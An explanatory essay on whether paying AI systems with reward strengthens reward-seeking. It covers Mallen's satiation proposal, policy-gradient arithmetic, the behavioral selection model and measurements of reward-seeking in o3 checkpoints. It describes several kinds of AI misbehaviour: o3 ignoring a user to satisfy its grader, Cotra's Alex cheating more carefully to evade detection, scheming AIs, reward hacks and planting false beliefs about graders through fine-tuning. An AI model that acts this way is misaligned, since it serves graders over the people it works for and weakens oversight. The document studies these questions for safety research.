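# Whether paying AI systems with reward strengthens the reward-seeking disposition it relies on

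## What does it mean to pay an AI system with reward, and what is the worry?

Paying an AI system with reward is a proposed way to keep it cooperative when it has come to want high scores from its training process. The developer gives the system the scores it wants, and in return the system does nothing to undermine the developer's control. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, which Alex Mallen wrote for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in March 2026, sets out a detailed version of the idea. But the same scores also train the system, so paying with them may strengthen the desire for high scores that made the payment necessary.

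### How reward trains a language model

A language model is a neural network that writes text piece by piece. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Developers first train the network to predict large amounts of existing text, and then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the basic loop. The model receives a prompt and writes a completion, a grader gives the completion a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in response. This repeats, often for thousands or millions of batches. The grader can be a second model that imitates human judgement, a program that runs tests on code, or a person.

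In its simplest form the adjustment is

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(y | x)

where x is the prompt, y is the completion and π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y when it sees x. The term with the ∇ is a direction: move the weights that way and y becomes more likely. A is the advantage, the reward for y minus the reward one would have expected. If A is positive, the step makes y more likely. If A is negative, the step makes y less likely, and the size of A sets how far the weights move.

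Suppose a model writes four answers to one programming problem, and the grader gives 1 to the two that pass the tests and 0 to the two that fail. One scheme that Lambert describes sets the expected reward for each answer to the average reward of the other three. A passing answer then has an advantage of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, and a failing answer has 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. If all four had passed, every advantage would be zero, and the four rewards of 1 would not change the weights. So a high reward doesn't necessarily strengthen the behavior that earned it, though people often speak as if it does.

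Reinforcement changes a model's weights so that whatever produced a well-rewarded output is more likely to recur. "Whatever" is deliberately vague, because the formula for this change includes the text the model wrote and the score it got, but not the model's reason for writing it.

### Being shaped by reward and pursuing it

A model can score very well after this process without having any concept of reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives the example of a circuit that makes an AI grab trash whenever trash is in view. If grabbing trash earns reward, training increases the circuit's influence, even though the circuit contains nothing about graders or scores. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, had made the general point in 2022 that a system can consistently get reward without representing it.

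A reward-seeking system, by contrast, chooses its actions based on what it believes the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines the trait this way, as a matter of degree, and tests for it by changing what the model believes about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. If both systems came to believe that the grader disliked trash-grabbing, the reward-seeker would stop, while the trash-grabber would carry on as before.

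The test is necessary because a model that cares about the developer's intentions and a model that cares about the grader behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Their behaviour differs when the grader rewards something else. Højmark and colleagues give an example from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. A user asked for an odd number, but data alongside the request showed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model disregarded the request to satisfy the grader. The example is hand-picked, so it illustrates the definition but is not evidence of how common the behaviour is.

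Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs, because a model may reason about graders on programming tasks that resemble its training but hardly at all in casual conversation. Their definition covers both models that want reward for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. The difference matters to a developer who plans to pay a model with reward, because reward alone will not satisfy a model that wants it only as a means.

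Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, which Mallen wrote in January 2026, groups reward-seeking with similar motives aimed at doing well in training and evaluation. One system might want a high reward on the current episode, meaning the stretch of actions that share a reward. Another might want strong reinforcement of each single action, and a third might want developers to deploy it, whatever reward it gets. Mallen expects these motives for much the same reason, since each is a single simple goal that works well across many training tasks without reasoning about a distant end. Developers can satisfy a system that wants reward on the episode by giving it a high number, but they would have to give up much more to satisfy one that wants its own weights to do the company's most important work.

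The words "want" and "believe" imply less here than they would about a person. Mallen and Shlegeris use motives to predict which outputs follow which inputs, and do not claim that the network contains a part resembling a desire.

### Mallen's proposal

Mallen compares some unintended AI motives to hunger. Hunger isn't a virtue, but a good person can be hungry, and hunger becomes dangerous mainly when someone has to lie or steal to eat. He thinks these motives take very little to satisfy, and that a developer who refuses to satisfy them gives the system a reason to get what it wants by other means.

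Mallen illustrates the danger with Alex, the AI in a takeover scenario by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Alex wants reward and sometimes cheats to get it. The developers catch some of the cheating and train against it, and Alex learns to cheat more carefully. In his retelling, the developers ask Alex what it wants and run experiments to check. They find that Alex would not trade a guaranteed reward of 1 for any option with more than a 1% chance of a reward of 0. From then on, they give Alex a reward of 1 at the end of every task unless they have caught it undermining their control, plus a small bonus for good work so that it keeps trying.

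In this story, "giving a reward of 1" means computing the change in weights that such a reward would cause, without applying it to the model in use. Alex doesn't care whether anyone deploys the altered copy, a preference that Mallen admits is implausibly specific. Developers could instead let the reward change the model in use, as in ordinary training, or make no update and tell the model that its score is 1 whatever it does, as in *early stage empirical work on spillway motivations*. All three methods count as payment in reward, but only in ordinary training does the reward directly change the weights of the model in use.

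The amount of the payment comes from a calibration step. The developer takes a task of the kind the system will do in use and fixes a neutral outcome for a system caught misbehaving, such as no payment, or the average reward over the last 10,000 steps of training. The developer also chooses a satiation fraction, say 0.99. Then, through honest experiments in which the developer really does pay, the developer looks for a cheap outcome S that leaves the system roughly indifferent between two offers:

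- S for certain, with an optional bonus for doing the task well;
- a 99% chance of whatever cheap outcome the system wants most, and otherwise the neutral outcome.

The certain offer represents cooperation and the gamble represents subversion. If the neutral outcome is worth 0 and the best cheap outcome is worth 1, ignoring the bonus, a system indifferent between the offer and the gamble values S at 0.99. A system that gets S for cooperating can gain only 0.01 more by seizing the best cheap outcome, and it loses 0.99 if the attempt fails. By Mallen's calculation, such a system would try to take over only if it thought its chance of success was higher than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will pay. A system 90% confident of payment would need a chance better than about 89%. The less the system trusts the developers to pay, the lower this threshold becomes. Overconfidence also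 weakens the protection, because a system may handle a stated lottery sensibly and still overestimate its chances in a real attempt.

The developer repeats the experiment on different tasks, since the right S for a conversation may be wrong for a programming job. The method suits desires that reset with each task. Developers could not repeat the same offer to a system that wanted its weights stored forever, because they will ultimately either store the weights or not.

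The philosopher Nick Bostrom used similar arithmetic earlier, in a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) that Byrnes quotes in *Reward button alignment*. Bostrom imagined an AI that gets 99% of its possible satisfaction from a first "reward token", 99% of the remainder from a second, and so on. If disloyalty always carried at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and loyalty less than 1%, the AI would always stay loyal. Byrnes replies that Bostrom's scheme requires installing a chosen final goal in an AI, which nobody now expects to do. Mallen's version avoids that particular problem by measuring and using whatever easily satisfied wants training has left in the AI.

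He claims many benefits. A satiated system has more reason to stay under its developers' control, less to gain from overthrowing them or helping their adversaries, and a payment to lose if they catch it acting dangerously. It may be more willing to admit what it wants. If it is otherwise well-meaning, its better motives may influence its behavior more once its desire for reward is satisfied, which could improve work that humans find hard to check, especially safety research. Payment would also set a cooperative precedent with later systems and might fulfill a moral obligation to this one.

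Mallen thinks the biggest obstacle at present is finding out what a system wants. He tried the procedure on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using an essay question about the Stamp Act as the task. In one attempt, the model reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity with $5 more for a good answer, but Mallen says he set up the offers wrongly, so that the certain option could not be the worse one. In the other, the model declined to choose and denied having preferences of the sort he described. Two such conversations are not enough to determine whether the model lacks wants that would take little to satisfy or is reluctant to admit having them.

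### The worry and the reply to it

A reward-seeking system cooperates because it expects reward, and the developer then rewards it for cooperating. If that reward enters training with a positive advantage, the update strengthens whatever produced the cooperation, including the expectation of reward. Mallen and Shlegeris describe the mechanism in general terms, saying that reinforcement learning increases the influence of the patterns inside the AI that favoured the rewarded action. On this reasoning, each reward secures some cooperation now but makes the system cooperate a little more for the sake of reward, and perhaps a little less for any other reason. Other people can also influence such a system because, as Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes, whoever can promise it reward can sway it.

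Byrnes describes a starker link between payment and wanting. He imagines an AI whose reward comes from a button on the wall, and compares the button to an addictive drug. A few "hits" are enough to make the AI want more, but hearing about the button is not. He is writing about hypothetical AI that learns roughly as a brain does, though, and language models learn by a different procedure, so for them the comparison is a guess that needs testing. Mallen has a related concern, about training for effort rather than payment. If developers train a satiated system to restore its effort, he writes, the training might cause "hedonic adaptation", after which no payment that is easy to provide would satisfy the system, or the threat of losing one would matter much less to it.

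On the opposing view, the same formula implies that rewarding cooperation makes cooperation more likely. A system that has thoroughly learned that cooperation is rewarded will cooperate, and a developer who cannot read its motives can judge it only by its conduct anyway. Withholding the reward can make cooperation less likely, because a cooperative answer that scores below expectation gets a negative advantage. That is a strange way to treat a system the developer hopes to keep on good terms with. The system also wanted reward before anyone offered it any for cooperating, and a few more rewarded steps may change little after the very many that formed that wish.

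Much of this disagreement is about which situations matter. When a competent grader is watching and rewards the right thing, it is hard to object to a motive that produces cooperation. The worry is about tasks where the grader is mistaken or absent, or where someone else gives the reward. A desire for reward that grew through well-judged payments could cause harm in those tasks, and nobody could have predicted it from the behaviour that earned the payments.

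### What "strengthen" can mean

Both sides speak of strengthening a motive, and the word covers at least three changes. Take a programming assistant with some wish for reward.

Paying the AI might increase the frequency of its reward-seeking, meaning how often the wish for a high score guides its actions. For example, that wish might decide its approach in 10 of every 100 programming tasks before the payments and in 40 afterwards.

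The wish for reward might gain priority, meaning that it outweighs other motives more heavily. For example, an assistant that used to side with the grader over the user only on minor matters, such as code layout, might start doing what the grader favors even when the user has expressly forbidden it. A change in priority shows only when motives conflict.

Or the wish might arise in more kinds of situations. For example, an assistant that used to think about graders only when programming might start thinking about them when it gives medical advice or checks another AI's work.

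The frequency and priority of reward-seeking can vary independently. An assistant might think about its score in every task but drop the thought whenever honesty was at stake, which is high frequency with low priority. Another might ignore reward everywhere except in programming contests, where it would let reward override everything else. A developer could accept higher frequency on tasks where the grader and the user agree. Higher priority is harder to accept, because it determines what the assistant does when they disagree.

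The distinctions build on Mallen and Shlegeris's definition of influence. They call a pattern inside an AI highly influential if it significantly changes the probabilities of actions across many contexts. They suggest one could make this precise by removing the pattern from the network and measuring how much the probabilities of the model's actions change in a given context. The average change over many contexts would rise with frequency, priority or reach, so an experimenter could not tell from the average alone which of them had changed.

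How strongly a motive affects behavior at a given moment is separate from how strong the underlying disposition is. A person who has just eaten isn't looking for food but will be by evening. Similarly, a model guaranteed the top score may behave as if it had no interest in scores, because nothing it does can raise its score further, even though its weights haven't changed. Mallen relies on this effect but also warns about it. He describes an AI whose motives are 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious and misaligned. Once the 90% is satisfied, the ambitious part in effect drives all of the AI's behavior, even though its dispositions haven't changed, though the satisfied part would still care about not getting caught.

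The same effect can mislead anyone measuring whether payment strengthens reward-seeking. A system tested while it is still being paid could show a fading wish for reward, even as training makes the underlying wish more frequent, stronger and broader in scope. Reward-seeking could also surge in a test run just after payments stop, even though the model's weights have not changed.

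## What does a rewarded training step strengthen?

Rewarding a system changes its underlying disposition only by changing its weights. The rule for changing them follows in a few lines from the aim of raising the average reward. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives the rule for language models.

### From average reward to a change in weights

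For a single prompt x, the average reward is

J = Σ π(y | x) r(y)

where the sum covers every completion y that the model could write, and r(y) is the reward for it. Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so J rises fastest in the direction

∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x) r(y) ∇ log π(y | x)

The second form uses the identity ∇π = π ∇ log π. It is an average over completions, weighted by how likely the model is to write each one. Nobody can list every possible completion, but a developer can estimate the average by sampling a few from the model, multiplying each one's ∇ log π by its reward, and taking the mean.

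The developer then subtracts the same number b from every reward. On average this makes no difference, because it changes the sum by

b Σ π ∇ log π = b Σ ∇π = b ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so no change in the weights can raise them all at once. But subtracting b from the reward makes updates from small samples much less noisy. If every answer to a task scores between 0.8 and 1, raw rewards push up the probability of whichever answers the model happened to write, including the worst. If b is the expected reward, the reward minus b is called the advantage, and it is negative for answers that score below b.

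Credit assignment is the division of this change among the parts of an attempt. A completion is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Mishra and colleagues prove that when the only reward comes at the end, the widely used method they study multiplies every token's term by the same advantage, so filler gets as much credit as the decisive step.

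Suppose a model reasons in writing before it answers a programming question, and its reasoning includes the sentence "the grader will probably check the edge cases". If the answer earns above-average reward, the training step makes that sentence more likely along with the code. A sentence about what the user needs would have received the same credit. Over many attempts, much of this effect cancels out, because training raises and lowers the probability of a phrase about equally if it appears equally often in good and bad answers. The lasting effect is to strengthen whatever tends to accompany above-average reward, whether or not it helped to earn it.

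A rewarded training step changes each weight in the network in proportion to how much a small change in that weight would have raised the probability of the rewarded text. The step therefore strengthens the influence of motives that made the text more likely and weakens the influence of motives that made it less likely.

### Turner's argument and the replies to it

Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not, in general, what a capable system trained on it optimises for. Many people had expected such a system to end up wanting reward. In his example, a person presses a button that delivers reward whenever an AI puts trash in a can. At those moments the AI's computation probably concerns the trash, the can and its own arm, so the update strengthens its habit of grabbing trash. Later the AI learns, correctly, that the button causes the updates. It could now press the button itself, but Turner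 questions why it would. Pressing the button would reinforce that behaviour, but thoughts about reward had not produced the AI's earlier successes, so training had not strengthened them.

Turner's argument also covers systems that already act for reward. Someone on the way to eat pizza may be thinking that the shop is nearby, or that the pizza will be very rewarding. If the second thought leads to the meal, the reward strengthens that thought, and the person becomes slightly more inclined to act for reward. Turner remarks that the most direct way for a system to become more of a reward optimiser is to already make decisions based on reward, and then to have credit assignment extend that way of deciding. A system that cooperates because a developer offers it reward already decides this way, so the reassurance Turner's argument gives about an AI that has never considered reward does not apply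 to it.

Turner later limited the argument to policy-gradient training of the kind derived above. He also withdrew the general claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, because training can also build new ones. In 2025 he added that he had overlooked pretraining when he dismissed the idea that a system would think about reward early in training. He had asked why it wouldn't just as easily think about turning the walls blue. But a language model has learned about rewards and graders from ordinary text before its first rewarded step, so it may have thoughts about reward that training can reinforce from the start.

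Some critics replied that, for a system that understands its situation, the rule "do what I expect to earn reward" earns more reward than the rule "complete the task". The two rules recommend different actions whenever the grader makes mistakes, so gradient descent should favour the first over time. Turner answers that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward. Evolution, for example, selected for reproductive success but produced people who mostly want other things. The critics have the better case where graders err often, if the system sometimes acts on the reward rule, since an update cannot strengthen an action the system never takes.

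Another reply is that this kind of training can itself produce a system that tracks reward. A simple network trained with two levers, where only the left one gives reward, learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the right. A network that also receives a record of its past rewards, and has trained through many such switches, changes levers after a few failures even though its weights are now frozen. The same training formula produced a fixed habit in the first network and a general method of following reward in the second. A language model offered payment in its prompt is closer to the second network, because the offer can change its behaviour without further training.

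### Two motives that compete

An invented example shows when rewarding cooperation strengthens reward-seeking and when it weakens it. At the start of each task, a system acts from reward-seeking with probability p and from helpfulness with probability 1 − p. Reward-seeking leads it to cooperate at a rate cR, helpfulness at a rate cH. The developer gives 1 for cooperation and 0 for anything else, so the average reward is

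J = p cR + (1 − p) cH

Training adjusts the log-odds of reward-seeking, log(p / (1 − p)), which keeps p between 0 and 1. A small rise in the log-odds raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, and each unit of p is worth cR − cH in reward. The expected push toward reward-seeking is therefore

p(1 − p)(cR − cH)

Let p be 0.3 and cH be 0.9, and suppose that reward-seeking produces cooperation only 60% of the time because the system isn't sure that cooperation will be rewarded. The push is 0.3 × 0.7 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.063, so rewarding cooperation makes this system less reward-seeking. The average reward is 0.81, and the four possible events contribute as follows.

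| Motive and result | How often | Advantage | Push on reward-seeking each time | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, cooperates | 0.18 | +0.19 | +0.133 | +0.024 |
| Reward-seeking, fails to cooperate | 0.12 | −0.81 | −0.567 | −0.068 |
| Helpfulness, cooperates | 0.63 | +0.19 | −0.057 | −0.036 |
| Helpfulness, fails to cooperate | 0.07 | −0.81 | +0.243 | +0.017 |

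When reward-seeking leads an AI system to cooperate, the reward strengthens reward-seeking, so the worry about rewarding AI systems is correct in those cases. But when helpfulness leads the system to cooperate, the same reward strengthens helpfulness, and reward-seeking leads to cooperation less reliably than helpfulness does.

Suppose the developer now credibly promises to reward cooperation, and cR rises to 0.99. The push becomes 0.21 × 0.09, or about +0.019. The developer is giving the same reward for the same behaviour as before, but the promise has made reward-seeking the more reliable source of cooperation, so training now favours it. Most of the push comes from the tasks on which helpfulness fails, which contribute +0.019. The rewards for cooperation nearly cancel, contributing +0.015 through reward-seeking and −0.014 through helpfulness. If the developer could make helpfulness equally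 reliable, the average push would disappear.

When both rates are 0.9, a reward for cooperation raises the log-odds by 0.07 if the system acted from reward-seeking and lowers them by 0.03 if it acted from helpfulness. Acting from helpfulness is more common by just enough to make the average change zero. Individual rewards still shift the balance, and nothing corrects those shifts, so the balance can drift far by chance. These figures assume that the system settles on its motive in a separate step, for instance by writing down its reason. If the reason never appears in the text, training credits each motive according to how well it predicts the action. The average change is the same, but when the rates are equal, a single reward then has no effect on the balance.

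When two motives have equal cooperation rates, adding a third with a lower rate changes the result. Suppose the system acts from helpfulness on 50% of tasks, from reward-seeking on 30% and from carelessness on 20%, with cooperation rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4. The average reward is 0.8. Each motive's push is its share of tasks times its cooperation rate minus that average, which gives +0.05 for helpfulness, +0.03 for reward-seeking and −0.08 for carelessness. Reward strengthens both helpfulness and reward-seeking, but it strengthens helpfulness more because helpfulness has the larger share.

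*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a mixture of any number of fixed policies, the shares of those that earn less than the best shrink toward zero, and among equally good policies, whichever starts ahead pulls further ahead. On this result, rewarding cooperation would favour whichever motive already predominates in a system, helpfulness or reward-seeking, even if both motives produced equally good cooperation.

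*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, shows the same process with random sampling. Simulated training runs started from a point where two equally rewarded actions were equally likely, and they ended far apart, depending on which action happened to come up early. Larger batches and smaller steps narrowed the spread. In another simulation, an honest way of doing a task earned 0.8 on average, and a reward hack, meaning a way of scoring well that defeats the task's purpose, earned 1. When the hack began rare, the simulated system learned the honest method first and turned to the hack only under much longer training. Similarly, in the two-motive formula, with the same gap of 0.09 between the rates, the push toward reward-seeking is about twenty times weaker at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.3. Geodesic cautions that such results depend on how the model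 turns adjustable numbers into probabilities, and other choices could remove the larger motive's tendency to pull ahead.

### Signs of the same process in trained models

Barzdukas and colleagues also tested the idea on real language models. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. After this training, the model picked each name about half the time. The researchers then rewarded correct answers on questions labelled A, without rewarding either name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on questions labelled A and fell from 40% to zero on those labelled B, although the questions differed only in their labels.

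The pattern also held in larger models, and when the characters were distinguished by whether they reasoned in English or Chinese instead of by name. Reward can therefore select the source of a behaviour without scoring that source, which then governs behaviour in other situations. However, the researchers had built two clearly separated characters into the model, and an ordinary model's motives may not be so clearly separated.

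The two-motive example also doesn't show how widely a reinforced motive spreads. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with small models trained from scratch on nine million puzzle games. A familiar tool, such as a key for a chest, usually worked, but after several failures it was better to try another tool. Reinforcement learning could teach the models to switch, but near the limit of what they could learn, the models in nearly every run learned to switch on all the test rules or on none. Of 210 runs, 138 produced models that learned to switch on none of the nine rules, 53 on all nine, and 19 on some. In one run, the model's probability of switching on a particular obstacle rose by 93 percentage points even though it never tried the alternative tool there during training. The training had strengthened a general skill,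 switching after the usual tool fails, which carried over to cases that had earned no reward.

Reward-seeking could spread in the same way, so that rewards for programming also strengthened it in unrewarded tasks. An experiment on puzzle tools can't establish that, but this one does show that reinforcement can strengthen actions that were not themselves rewarded.

The same experiments show that training can make a useful tendency rarer. When the games used to build the models showed the right switch in at most 1 of 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Using the familiar tool still earned rewards, and training cut the models' already small probability of switching by a quarter to a half. Whether a run learned to switch depended on the expected number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt switched and won. With about 35 such groups, a run had even odds of learning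 the switch. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had earlier seemed unlearnable. By analogy, a rare wish for reward might fade if other motives produce the rewarded behavior. Offering payment could reverse this by making the wish influence behavior often enough for training to strengthen it.

### Paying every output the same

If every output gets the same reward, every advantage is zero, as when all four answers to one programming problem pass. This holds exactly in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method that Mishra and colleagues analyse, because GRPO uses the average reward of a group of answers to one prompt as the expected reward. Adding a flat bonus to ordinary scores also leaves the advantages unchanged, because it raises each score and the average by the same amount.

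Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that when every answer in a group earns the same reward c, the advantage is (c − c) / (0 + ε) = 0, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A lemma in *ExTra* (2026) covers the full formula, including its limits on the size of each step. The part of the update that depends on reward is exactly zero, so only a separate penalty for drifting from an earlier version of the model, if the developer uses one, can still change the weights. Engineers treat such groups as wasted computation, but they might be useful to a developer who wants to give a system reward without training it.

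Some other methods estimate the expected reward from past experience. If that estimate is 0.6 when every output starts receiving a reward of 1, each output has an advantage of +0.4, which shrinks as the estimate rises toward 1. The average update is still zero, because a constant multiplied by ∇ log π averages to zero. But each step makes the sampled outputs somewhat more likely, and these random changes can accumulate.

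The payment in Mallen's proposal can vary, because the system loses it if the developers catch it undermining their control. Suppose each payment is 1 and they catch one attempt in a group of eight. The average is 7/8, so each of the seven paid attempts gets +0.125 and the caught attempt gets −0.875, before any division by the spread. If the system cooperates 99% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain only cooperation and produce no reward-driven update. Payment for good conduct therefore trains a reliable system much less than the number of payments would suggest.

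The small bonus for good work is a less obvious source of change. In a group with rewards of 1.00, 1.00, 1.01 and 1.01, the plain advantages are ±0.005. Dividing them by the standard deviation, also 0.005, gives ±1, the same as if two answers had earned 1 and two had earned 0. A bonus can therefore be negligible to a satisfied system and still train it as strongly as a much larger one. If reward-seeking produces better work in pursuit of the bonus, the training step will favour it. Developers could avoid this by leaving out the division, as Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did in their experiments, or by keeping payments out of the deployed model's training.

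### When both motives contribute to one action

The most serious flaw in the two-motive example is that it gives each action a single motive. A system may cooperate both because it wants to help and because it expects a reward. Geodesic calls this "motivational superposition", in which several drives contribute to an action and no single one is the reason for it. Geodesic's formula still mixes the actions that each motive would produce alone, so the motives still compete for influence. That competition can disappear if the motives' contributions add up within a single decision.

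Suppose, again as an illustration, that each motive contributes a score in favour of cooperating, and that the chance of cooperation, P, is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is the total score. Helpfulness contributes 2 and reward-seeking, before any offer, contributes 0, so P is about 88%. Training adjusts a multiplier on each contribution, starting at 1. The expected push on each multiplier is P(1 − P) times that motive's contribution, which is +0.21 for helpfulness and 0 for reward-seeking.

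An offer of payment then makes reward-seeking contribute 1. The chance of cooperation rises to about 95%, and the pushes become +0.09 for helpfulness and +0.045 for reward-seeking. As long as reward-seeking makes cooperation more likely, rewarding cooperation strengthens reward-seeking, however reliable helpfulness is. The push toward helpfulness has fallen by more than half, because cooperation is now so likely that there is less left to learn. Matching the two motives' success rates removed the average push in the competing version, but it doesn't prevent reward-seeking from being strengthened here.

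Nobody has established which description fits language models better, and the answer may vary with the task. A model that writes "I should do this because the user needs it" and then acts accordingly may come close to choosing one motive. Several influences can more easily act at once when a model decides quickly without written reasoning. A developer who knew only how often the system cooperated could not tell these cases apart, and so could not tell whether rewarding the system strengthened or weakened its reward-seeking.

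The example also holds the two cooperation rates fixed, while real training can change them. A rewarded step might make helpfulness more effective without changing how often it operates. It might also change a belief but not the motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a well-meaning AI that loses reward because it won't write a fixed answer into its code to pass a faulty test. Training might make it want to pass faulty tests, or might make it believe that the developers had wanted the fixed answer. Similarly, a system could learn from repeated payments that its developers keep their promises. It would then cooperate more readily when they offered reward, without wanting reward any more than before.

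### What the behavioral selection model predicts

In a model published in December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris consider which motives survive many training steps, rather than what a single step does. They trace the consequences of an AI's actions on a causal diagram, where a motive gains influence if the behaviour it produces causes it to be selected. In their main example, a programming AI earns reward for passing tests, some of which are mistaken, and for getting high scores from a second AI that grades its work. Training favours a motive to pass the correct tests, but it more strongly favours one that also leads the AI to pass the mistaken tests and score well with the second AI.

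Three kinds of motive can do as well as possible in this setting. One is reward-seeking or a similar motive. Another is scheming, in which an AI with some long-term aim earns reward in order to keep its influence. The third is a patchwork of narrow drives that together produce the rewarded behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris compare selection among these motives to Bayesian inference, in which the answer depends on a starting probability as well as the evidence. The starting probabilities come from pretraining, how simple a motive is for the network to represent, and other features of the training process. They note that many current models probably finish training without learning hacks that would have earned reward, because the models never tried them.

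The model predicts that paying an AI system to cooperate favours every motive that produces cooperation in the same situation. Helpfulness, reward-seeking and patient scheming may all do so, and payment alone does not favour one over another. The result therefore depends a good deal on how strong each motive is at the start and on the range of motives that come up during training. Riché, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, argue that reward leaves motives largely undetermined and can evaluate only those the system explores. They think developers could therefore influence which motives arise without blocking access to high reward. A developer who pays its systems would do this by encouraging helpful reasons for cooperating before the rewarded steps begin.

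Variety in the rewarded tasks favours reward-seeking. A narrow habit is reinforced only on the tasks where it applies, while a wish for reward can be reinforced on all of them, and it also guides the system on unfamiliar tasks for which it has no habit yet. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical exercise from March 2026, simulates this. It divides attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't, and both the reasoning and the skills improve with use and carry over between similar tasks. When reward-seeking had an average advantage in skill and carried over at least as well as the narrower skills, more varied training made it more likely to dominate, even if it started out rarer. The exercise assumes that improvement in one way of working doesn't improve the other, which is unlikely in a real model. Helpfulness can be general too, so variety favours reward-seeking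 over narrow habits more clearly than over a broad wish to help.

Payment might also change a schemer, an AI that pursues reward only as a means to a long-term aim. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that if such an AI never has occasion to do anything but pursue reward, it could gradually lose the unused aim and become a plain reward-seeker. A developer might prefer this increase in reward-seeking to an AI that remains a schemer. This is speculative, and a schemer that sometimes acted on its long-term aim would keep that aim in use.

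Selection by developers, by contrast, works against open reward-seeking, because they test models before release and may reject or retrain one that takes a large reward for doing something harmful. Mallen and Shlegeris conclude that, when such testing is taken into account, an open reward-seeker is no longer among the best-adapted systems. A developer who keeps a reward-seeking system and pays it gives up part of this selection pressure, whatever the individual payments do to the weights.

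The model handles the order of events less well. If an early penalty stops a system from trying some action, the system never gets the later rewards for that action, and a diagram of one typical episode doesn't show this. According to the follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, the model also leaves out many of the more concrete ways motives can arise. The model's predictions are most useful where two motives clearly lead to different actions under the same reward.

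Mallen's proposed trials for finding out what a system wants can create such a difference. Some would offer a real reward for a choice that helps nobody, and a system acting from helpfulness would have little reason to accept the offer. Suppose a system accepts 99% of the time when it acts from reward-seeking and 10% of the time when it acts from helpfulness. With p still at 0.3, a training step that rewarded acceptance would push toward reward-seeking by 0.21 × 0.89, or about 0.19. That is ten times the push from the promised payment for cooperation, so a developer who runs these trials has good reason to keep their results out of the training data.

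## Do language models become more reward-seeking as training continues?

In at least one large training run, a language model did become more reward-seeking as training continued. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI testing group Apollo Research, reported measuring reward-seeking in four checkpoints, or saved copies, of the reasoning model o3. The later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. All four came from capability training, which is reinforcement learning meant to make a model better at difficult tasks, and none had gone through safety training. Nobody was paying these models to cooperate, so the results concern the effects of reward in ordinary training.

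### Giving a model false beliefs about its grader

To test whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, the researchers had to change those beliefs and as little else as possible. They expected that stating the grader's preference in the prompt would fail. The beliefs were odd, for instance that OpenAI's leaders insist on a certain kind of loop, so a model would probably not adopt them from a prompt. A capable model might also treat the statement as a test and do whatever it thought the tester wanted.

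They used synthetic document fine-tuning instead, which trains the model a little further on invented memos, news articles, papers and forum threads, all written as though some claim were true. The model learns the claim much as it learned facts from ordinary text in pretraining. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show an AI acting on that information, so the model has no behaviour to copy.

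A single set of documents leaves the result ambiguous. Suppose the documents describe a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, to longer for-loops. If the model then writes more comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have concluded that users like comprehensions too. The researchers ran into this problem in early trials, when a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leaders learned of a fictional EU regulation requiring comprehensions, reasoned that the leaders would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions for that reason.

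So they set the grader against someone else. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy trains on the reverse. Each party gets about 4,600 documents of nearly equal total length. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the measure is

gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

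where R is the share of answers that use comprehensions. A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows users has −100, and one that ignores both has zero.

The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against EU law, which they included as a control because a model has little reason to think about it while programming. They repeated every comparison with the choice between single and double quotation marks, and again with the choice between two ways of handling errors. None of these style choices affects whether the code is correct.

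The averages over tasks use log-odds because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much closer to that limit. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 90% to about 93% both multiply the odds by 1.5, so they count equally.

### Testing the measure on models with known preferences

Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on models whose aims they already knew. They turned OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b into three model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw. One tried to please the grader, another tried to please users, and the third tried to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each model was trying to please every time. For example, the grader-pleasing model favoured the grader over users by 81 points on comprehensions.

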